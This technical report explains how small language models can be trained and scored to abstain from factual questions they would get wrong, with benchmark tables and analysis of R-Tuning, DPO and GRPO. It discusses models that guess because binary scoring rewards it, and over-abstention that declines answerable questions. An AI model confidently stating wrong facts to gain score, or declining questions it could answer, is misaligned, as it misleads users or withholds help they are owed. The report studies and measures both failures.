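# Training small language models to say "I don't know"

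## What it means for a model to abstain, and how to score it

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one word after another. Training sets the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Small language models (here, up to about 14 billion parameters) need little computing power, and some can run on a laptop, but they store fewer facts than models many times larger. When a small model lacks a fact, it often produces a fluent, specific and wrong answer. Such an answer, stated as fact when the model could have declined to answer, is called a hallucination.

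In this report, a model abstains when it declines to answer a factual question, for instance by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the word more widely to include refusing harmful requests. That is a separate problem, since a model may well know the answer to a harmful question. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model says it doesn't know and then offers a guess. A grader has to count such a response as either an abstention or an answer, and the choice can change the results.

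### Two gaps between small and large models

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Two models can have similar rates of correct answers but very different rates of wrong answers and abstentions. SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for two of the company's models, whose sizes are not public. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

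A small model can therefore trail a large one in two ways, with fewer correct answers and with more wrong ones. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Small model, before training | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Small model, perfect abstention | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Small model, random abstention on half the questions | 15 | 35 | 50 |
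| Small model, excessive abstention | 10 | 5 | 85 |

With perfect abstention, the small model declines exactly the 70 questions it would have got wrong. It then makes no errors, compared with the large model's 40. But it still has only 30 correct answers, compared with the large model's 60, because abstaining doesn't give it the facts it lacks.

A small model can make as few false statements as a large one without having learned which questions it can answer correctly. Deciding by coin toss whether to answer each question reduces the small model's errors to 35, below the large model's, but also removes half its correct answers. Excessive abstention reduces errors further, but the model then answers only 15 questions in 100.

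There is some reason to think small models can learn the former. OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model, because a model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge its confidence each time. But this example is a convenient one, because on English trivia a small model has patchy knowledge of nearly everything and so has to judge its confidence too. Wen and colleagues cite small-scale fine-tuning experiments in which weaker models tended to gain more in abstention than stronger ones, though weaker models also have more errors to remove.

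### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other birthdays, so a model has to memorize it. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of such facts, that if a model's probabilities match the training text, its error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear in the text only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining and does not make hallucination inevitable afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it replied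 "I don't know" to everything else.

They argue that the errors remain after later training because of how people grade models. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and 0 from abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Abstaining can only be the better choice if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know".

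Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none, and the tenth could still score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing a hallucination. By accuracy alone, o4-mini (24%) would rank above gpt-5-thinking-mini (22%), even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Teaching a model to abstain can therefore lower its benchmark scores, as we will see with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model.

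The mathematics here is trivial, as the paper says, and the argument depends mainly on the empirical claim that developers select and tune models to do well on such scores. Kalai and colleagues assert this more than they measure it. In reinforcement learning, however, the score is the training signal itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that the standard reward has only two values, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones. When abstaining earns the same reward as an incorrect response, training directly reinforces guesses that happen to be right.

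### When an answer is worth the risk

The remedy is a ternary reward, which gives abstention a value of its own. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *r*, somewhere between the two. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects from answering

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

This exceeds *r* when

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

With *r* = 0 the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. Raising *r* to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25%. At *r* = −1 abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold is zero and the model again has an incentive to guess. Wu and colleagues invert this relation, setting the reward for abstaining to 2*t* − 1 to get a threshold of *t*.

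Kalai and colleagues keep abstention at 0 and adjust the penalty instead. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering is worthwhile when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying through by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and the terms in *pt* cancel to leave *p* > *t*. The penalties for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.) Its successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the correct value and shows that awarding *t* for an abstention and nothing for an error works equally well. These schemes are all rescalings of one another. The threshold depends only on how far the score for abstaining is above the score for a wrong answer, as a fraction of the distance between the scores for a wrong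 and a correct answer.

The formula describes the best policy for a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. This requires something close to calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the small model in the example, which is right 30% of the time, cannot tell which questions it is more likely to get right, its *p* is 0.3 for every question. No value of *r* then produces useful abstention, because the best policy is the same for every question. The model should abstain on all 100 questions when *r* = 0 and answer all 100 when *r* = −0.5.

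The *Nature* paper tested four large models on SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule in each question. At the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Errors removed per correct answer lost

To judge whether training has taught a model something about its own knowledge, one has to compare what it gained with what it paid. A simple measure is the number of errors removed per correct answer lost:

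(wrong before − wrong after) / (correct before − correct after).

The baseline is a model that declines each question with the same probability *q*. It loses a share *q* of its wrong answers and the same share of its correct ones, so *q* cancels and the ratio of wrong to correct answers lost equals the ratio of wrong to correct answers before training. For the small model in the example, that is 70/30, or 2.3, however many questions it declines. For the large model, it is 40/60, or 0.67. A raw ratio of 2 would therefore be well above the baseline for the large model but below it for the small one.

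The idea is older than language models. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) studied classifiers that may decline to label an item. It defines "rejection quality" as the wrong-to-right ratio among the declined items divided by the same ratio among all items. If abstaining is the only thing that changes, this equals the number of errors removed per correct answer lost, divided by the same ratio under random abstention. A value of 1 means the abstentions are no better than chance.

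The 2026 experiment of Kalai and colleagues contains enough data to work the measure out for real models. It involved no training. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The paper reports accuracy and also accuracy minus error rate, so subtraction recovers the errors:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
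|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 4.3 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 3.3 | 0.81 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest raw ratio, but its ratio is nearly five times its baseline, about the same as GPT-5. Grok 4 has a higher raw ratio than Gemini 3 Pro but reaches only about 2.6 times its baseline. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is uncertain because it is based on a loss of three percentage points in rounded data. All four models did clearly better than chance, but they lost accuracy in the process.

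Whether a given ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer subtracts *L* times as many points as a correct one adds, abstaining improves the score when the ratio exceeds 1/*L*. With *L* = 1, the small model in the example scores 30 − 70 = −40 points if it answers every question, and 15 − 35 = −20 if it abstains at random on half of them. A better score under an error penalty therefore doesn't prove self-knowledge either, at least for a model that is wrong more often than right.

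The ratio should be reported with the number of correct answers that remain, because a model can score well on it and still be nearly useless as a source of answers. The excessive abstainer in the example removed 65 errors and lost 20 correct answers, a ratio of 3.3, which beats its baseline of 2.3. The ratio also doesn't show why correct answers were lost. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) classifies questions as known or unknown by whether the model answered them correctly before training. After training, the model may still answer a known question correctly, decline it (over-abstention), or answer it incorrectly (a kind of forgetting). Both kinds of loss lower the number of correct answers, and forgetting also adds an error.

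Sometimes correct answers increase. An and Xu's method, which also rewards correct answers, raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 48.8% to 59.4% on the dataset used for training, but lowered it from 68.4% to 61.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The ratio is meaningless in the first case because there is no loss of correct answers to divide by.

The term "hallucination rate" can also mislead, because it has two common definitions. Wu and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Other evaluations divide wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions, which raises the rates to 33% (26/78) and 99%. Under the second definition, any model that never abstains has a rate of 100%, however much it knows, so the large and small models in the example tie before training. Over-abstention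 lowers this rate, because each question the model needlessly declines adds to the denominator. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on questions paired with desired responses, adjusting its parameters to make those responses more probable. To teach abstention, researchers typically put questions to the model, keep the correct answers as targets and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". The labels have to come from the model's own performance because models differ in which questions they can answer. The weakness of SFT is that it only provides examples to imitate and doesn't mark a needless "I don't know" as a mistake. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which SFT made models too conservative, so they wrongly declined more questions.

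Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one of which is marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the new model drifts. Pairs for unknown questions mark "I don't know" as better than the wrong answer, while pairs for known questions mark the correct answer as better than "I don't know". The pairs for known questions train the model directly against over-abstention, which SFT does not do. Both studies of over-cautious SFT used DPO for this reason.

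Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need model responses written in advance. The model generates several responses to a question, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, within limits on how much one update can change the model. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model generates four responses. If three are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention scores above average, so training reinforces it. If one is correct and three are abstentions, training reinforces the correct answer and discourages abstaining. If all four are abstentions, every score equals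 the average, so the rewards provide no training signal.

### Unknown facts and unanswerable questions

A model may have to abstain because it lacks a fact or because the question can't be answered. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since she won two. "How old is my sister?" leaves out information the model needs. Wen and colleagues distinguish the two reasons in their framework, where answerability is a property of the query, while confidence in an answer also depends on the model.

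Models of every size should decline an unanswerable question, so the same training label works for all of them. A test made up only of such questions cannot detect over-abstention, because a model that declines everything gets full marks. A model may also learn to recognize unanswerable questions from their wording without learning anything about the limits of its own knowledge. But wording doesn't show which facts a model is missing. A question about an obscure footballer's birthplace can read exactly like one about a famous footballer's, and whether a model should answer depends on what that particular model retained from training.

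## What benchmarks show about model size, wrong answers and abstention

Larger models retain more facts, so they have fewer questions to decline. The number of wrong answers they give also depends on how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Several benchmarks now count wrong answers and abstentions separately for released models, so their results can show how much size alone reduces wrong answers.

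### Larger models know more but do not reliably guess less

The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the name of the 2020 Privy Council case that addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

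The main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests, because only three scored above zero.

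The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get fully right, including those it got partly right. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not fully right gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. GPT-5, for instance, got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or 49% of all questions.

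The other shares below are calculated the same way. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the benchmark. The last two rows use current scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
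| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The share of correct answers *c* is therefore about 59%, from *c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54. Scores from version 1.1 of the index are not comparable with those from the earlier version, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

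Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong. Among the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.1's share of correct answers is about 9 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, and its share of wrong answers is about 17 points higher. In both pairs, the model that knew more also gave more wrong answers, so differences in knowledge can't explain the differences in wrong answers.

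Most of these models have no published parameter count, so Jackson and colleagues studied size using open-weight models, whose parameters can be counted. Larger models were clearly more accurate, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower, and size alone did not predict index scores well. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2. Artificial Analysis attributes this to Llama's relatively low hallucination rate of 51%.

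Even if the hallucination rate is the same at every size, a small model gives more wrong answers, because the rate applies to the questions a model doesn't get right, and a small model has more of them. Suppose a small model gets 10% of questions right, a large one gets 60% right, and both have a hallucination rate of 50%. The small model gives wrong answers to 45% of all questions and the large one to 20%. The small model would have to abstain more often, lowering its hallucination rate to about 22%, to give as few wrong answers as the large one.

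Jackson and colleagues single out Nemotron Nano 9B V2, an NVIDIA model with 9 billion parameters, for scoring higher on the index than other models of similar or larger size. However, it may score higher simply because it declines more questions, since even random abstention raises a negative index.

### Recognizing questions that have no answer

The earlier *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of abstention and found even less benefit from size. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have false premises, some have no known answer, and many leave out a necessary detail. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstains.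 Llama 3.1 8B classified whether each response was an abstention and matched human labels 88% of the time.

The table shows average recall for several versions of Llama 3.1. The base models have only been pretrained. "Instruct" is Meta's chat version. Tülu 3 is a separate, openly published training recipe for the same base models, and its three rows show successive stages of training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
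|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 | – |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 | – |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |
| Instruct | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that size has almost no effect on abstention. The Instruct row supports this conclusion, since abstention rose by two percentage points in a model fifty times larger. The Tülu rows fit it less well, because at every stage the 70-billion-parameter model's abstention rate was 14 or 15 percentage points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The small difference in the Instruct row may therefore be partly due to how Meta trained its chat models.

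The differences among the 8-billion-parameter models are more informative about small models. All five versions started from the same pretrained network, yet their recall ranges from 0.43 to 0.66. The 8-billion-parameter model with Meta's training did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model with Tülu's. Later training can also reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.43 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly in both.

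However, these results are weak evidence of whether a model can identify facts it lacks, because detecting that a question omits the dog's weight doesn't require that ability.

### Equal scores with different error rates

Comparing the number of errors made by models that know about the same amount can help separate the effect of abstention from that of knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a pair of such models. The benchmark picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts models for a short overview of each subject and three details about it. For Robin Williams, the details might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter sorts responses into abstentions and attempts, then compares each attempt with a description of the subject to check whether the model wrote about roughly the right thing.

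Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B matched the description on 38.8% of questions. Llama failed to match it on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Gemma failed more often because it declined only 2.5% of the questions, while Llama declined 31.2%.

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, and their published rates allow the same calculation for larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Matched | Mismatched | Abstained | Mismatches as a share of all questions not matched |
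|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 68.2% | 25.4% | 6.4% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 55.4% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 75.9% | 23.5% | 0.6% | 98% |

The last column is close to the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, and it rises and falls as model size increases. Kimi K2, like Gemma, almost never abstains. It has fewer than half of Gemma's mismatches only because it recognizes about twice as many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B has about half as many matches as Kimi K2, but its mismatch rate is within seven points of Kimi K2's. Abstention training is meant to produce this kind of result in a small model, with far fewer correct answers than a large model but not many more wrong ones.

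Size still helps a great deal on this benchmark. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had an average mismatch rate of 55% on the questions they attempted, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. The two Llama 3.1 models declined similar shares of the questions, but the larger one had less than a quarter as many mismatches, so it was both more knowledgeable and better at declining unfamiliar subjects. Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions and still had about as many mismatches as matches.

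A response can also count as a match without getting the details right. Even when they had the right subject, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each got about half of the requested details wrong or left them out. The 30.0% therefore understates how often Llama's responses contained errors. The filter also agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove equal knowledge either. Gemma attempted nearly every question to reach 38.8%, while Llama attempted 69%. Llama would presumably have answered some of the remaining questions correctly if it had attempted them. In that case, it had more knowledge than Gemma, and abstaining lowered its error rate but also lost it some correct answers. The same problem affects any comparison between a model that abstains often and one that rarely does, because accuracy sets only a lower limit on the first model's knowledge.

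### Three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found even larger differences among smaller models. Of the 784 questions in the main test, 296 concern facts from before the models' training data ended. The other 488 are about supposedly later events, and a model should usually decline to answer them.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
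|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Correct, earlier facts | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, later events | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Share declined of later questions not answered correctly | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |

The overall accuracies are nearly equal, partly by coincidence. Llama correctly answered far more of the earlier questions but answered almost none of the later ones. Qwen got 95 of the later questions right, probably in some cases because they were wrongly classed as later. By the dataset's answer dates, 107 of the "later" questions fall before the stated cutoff, though some of those dates are wrong. Llama may therefore have declined questions it could have answered.

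Qwen still gave far more wrong answers than Llama, 402 compared with about 44 (calculated from Kazei's figures). But nearly all of the later questions name a year, and declining a question because it is about a recent event is easier than recognizing a gap in one's knowledge. Qwen seems to have relied on the year. All 147 of its abstentions were on later questions, and it answered 156 of the earlier ones wrongly.

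Kazei's results on PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, are a better comparison because they don't depend on recent dates. By a simple text match, Qwen3-1.7B got 15.6% right and Llama 3.2 3B got 16.4%. Qwen declined 1.7% of the questions and Llama declined 62.9%, so Qwen got about 83% wrong and Llama got 21% to 24% wrong, depending on how one grades Llama's correct answers. Size doesn't explain the difference in abstention, since Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, declined 1.6% and got about 84% wrong.

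Kazei suspects that post-training is the cause. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage in which developers tested what the model knew and generated refusals for questions it answered confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If Kazei is right, Llama 3.2 3B is already a small model trained to abstain.

There is also evidence that Llama could base its abstentions on real information about what it knows. Kazei trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it was about to answer correctly. Because the wording of some questions shows that they are hard, Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question. On PopQA, the probe was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best of these for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Most of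 the advantage for Llama remained after Kazei removed the questions Llama had declined. The probes used activations from before the model began its answer, so Qwen may still have a useful signal later. It is unclear whether Meta's training created Llama's signal or only taught the model to act on it.

Kazei also changed how often a single model, Qwen3-1.7B, abstains while keeping its stored facts the same, by finding a direction in its internal activations that distinguishes questions it declines from questions it gets wrong. Just before the model began its answer, Kazei pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction. In tests with 30 questions per group, a strong push away from abstention turned 77% of the declined questions into wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct.

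Pushing the model the other way, towards abstention, was harder. The push made 97% of the wrong answers open like a refusal, typically with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but the model often went on to answer anyway, and only 30% became real abstentions. Only 57% of the correct answers stayed correct under the same push, and most of the others became wrong. Making a model more inclined to abstain is therefore not enough to make it abstain on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

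These comparisons show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they abstain, and that a small model can have a low error rate without a large model's knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about how to produce such a model, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture, pretraining and later training, and their developers have not published most of the training data. Meta's refusal stage is a plausible cause of Llama's behavior, but something else in its training could be responsible. The Tülu models are closer to a controlled experiment because they share a base model with Meta's, but their recipe was not designed to isolate abstention.

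It is also unknown how many correct answers Llama 3.2 3B lost on PopQA by learning to decline questions. Finding out would require a version of the model that skipped the refusal stage. Calculating the number of errors removed per correct answer lost requires testing the same model before and after it learns to abstain.

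## R-Tuning: fine-tuning a model to decline the questions it gets wrong

R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is a form of supervised fine-tuning that addresses a flaw in the ordinary method. Ordinary fine-tuning pairs every question with its correct answer, whether or not the model can answer it correctly, so the training data contains thousands of examples of answering and none of declining. R-Tuning adds examples of declining, chosen by testing which questions the model gets wrong.

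### Turning wrong answers into training examples

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question in a training set once.
2. Compare the response with the reference answer and sort the question into the known or unknown group.
3. Add an expression of uncertainty to the unknown questions.
4. Fine-tune the model on both the known and the unknown questions.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the uncertainty. In their main version, every training example keeps its correct answer and continues with the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The example ends with "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. After training, the model answers every question and labels each answer as sure or unsure, so a user can ignore the unsure ones.

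The replacement version replaces the answer to each unknown question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known". When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a model trained this way answered that it was impossible to know. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning answered Lyon, but the right answer is Paris. Only the replacement version teaches a model to abstain, and the later papers discussed below test versions of it under the name R-Tuning.

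Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because the replacement version discards correct answers the model could have learned from. But the main version also trains the model to state facts it didn't know, with the word "unsure" as the only safeguard.

### The original results

The first experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The results from these 2023 models are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the method's effect at three model sizes.

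Zhang and colleagues trained each model on about 5,600 questions from ParaRel, such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" In a separate experiment, they used about 2,400 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They tested the models on new questions about the training topics and on questions about topics left out of training.

The table shows results for the replacement version. The paper reports the share of questions each model answered and its accuracy on those questions. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions answered correctly. "Before" refers to the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with every question it didn't answer correctly counted as wrong.

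| Test | Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 3B | 61%, 37% | 39%, 8% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| | 7B | 64%, 38% | 36%, 6% | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| | 13B | 67%, 38% | 33%, 6% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 3B | 39%, 18% | 61%, 23% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| | 7B | 43%, 20% | 57%, 9% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
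| | 13B | 42%, 23% | 58%, 7% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| MMLU, same topics | 3B | 21%, 1% | 79%, 5% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| | 7B | 33%, 4% | 67%, 5% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| | 13B | 43%, 24% | 57%, 18% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 33% for the ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. But it answered only 37% correctly, compared with 67% for the larger model.

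OpenLLaMA-3B got 36% of these questions right before any fine-tuning, and compared with that score, R-Tuning lost no correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning would have raised the score to 61%, and the model did not get that improvement with R-Tuning.

The model did learn something about which questions it could answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested the original pretrained model on only the ParaRel questions that the R-Tuned 3-billion-parameter model had answered rather than declined. The pretrained model got 71% of them right, about twice its score on the full test.

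On MMLU, the 3-billion-parameter model declined 94% of the questions after R-Tuning, and its choice of which to answer was no better than random. Before this training it had scored 21%, no better than guessing among four options, so the questions R-Tuning classed as known were mostly lucky guesses, and the labels contained almost no information about what the model knew.

The main version of R-Tuning answers every question, so Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision, which measures whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They sorted the answers from most to least confident and calculated *P*(*k*), the share of right answers among the first *k*. Average precision is the mean of *P*(*k*) over the positions where a right answer appears. If four sorted answers are right, wrong, right and wrong, *P* is 1 at the first right answer and 2/3 at the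 second, so the average precision is 0.83. If both wrong answers came first, it would be 0.42. When confidence is unrelated to correctness, average precision is close to the model's overall accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models gained more from R-Tuning. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning in four tests, covering familiar and new topics in both ParaRel and MMLU. The 3-billion-parameter model gained at most one point out of 100 on any test and lost 1.3 on one. The 7-billion-parameter model ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.3, while the 13-billion-parameter model gained between 0.4 and 16.9.

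Part of the largest model's advantage came from a weak baseline, though. On new ParaRel topics, ordinary fine-tuning gave the 13-billion-parameter model an average precision of 64, compared with 78 for the 7-billion-parameter model. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets at once, the average gains from the smallest model to the largest were 2.9, 0.2 and 4.3 points, so they did not increase steadily with size.

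The abstention table suggests only that larger models were better at applying what they had learned to unfamiliar topics. On familiar ParaRel topics, all three models removed about twice as many errors for each correct answer lost as random abstention would have. On new topics, the smallest model removed 1.2 times as many, the middle one 1.5 times and the largest 1.9 times.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions with no answer, such as ones about invented animals. The 3-billion-parameter model declined 87% to 96% of them after the main version of R-Tuning and over 98% after the replacement version. Because the test included only unanswerable questions, these high scores don't rule out over-abstention.

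### A re-test on newer models

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-tested R-Tuning as a comparison for their own reinforcement-learning method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine.

This version of R-Tuning differs slightly from the original. It samples the model several times, rather than once, to judge which questions the model can answer, and it replaces the answers to uncertain ones with "I don't know". The "before" figures come from the same models without further training, using a prompt that invited them to say "I don't know".

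Besides Natural Questions, the models took three tests they had not trained on: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

| Test | Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7%, 24.8% | 55.3%, 18.4% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
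| | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0%, 9.3% | 44.5%, 3.3% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6%, 55.4% | 27.1%, 8.7% | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7%, 35.4% | 33.3%, 4.5% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8%, 27.9% | 43.9%, 6.5% | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2%, 22.7% | 35.0%, 2.1% | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7%, 10.3% | 18.0%, 1.9% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0%, 52.6% | 11.1%, 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

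On Natural Questions, R-Tuning removed two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and just over a third of its correct answers. Qwen2.5 7B had a slightly higher ratio of errors removed to correct answers lost, but it declined 87% of the questions and got only 9% right. Its error rate was very low for a 7-billion-parameter model, but it answered too few questions to be of much use.

Both models did about three times as well as random abstention on TriviaQA, so what they learned from Natural Questions carried over to other trivia. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 16 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 18 errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if an error does at least roughly as much harm as a correct answer does good.

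Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on ARC-Challenge. It lost 87% of its correct answers and 89% of its wrong ones, almost exactly what it would have lost by declining at random. Its low error rate of 1.9% is therefore not evidence that it could distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Qwen2.5 7B did about twice as well as random, but it also lost 35 percentage points of correct answers while removing fewer than 9 points of errors.

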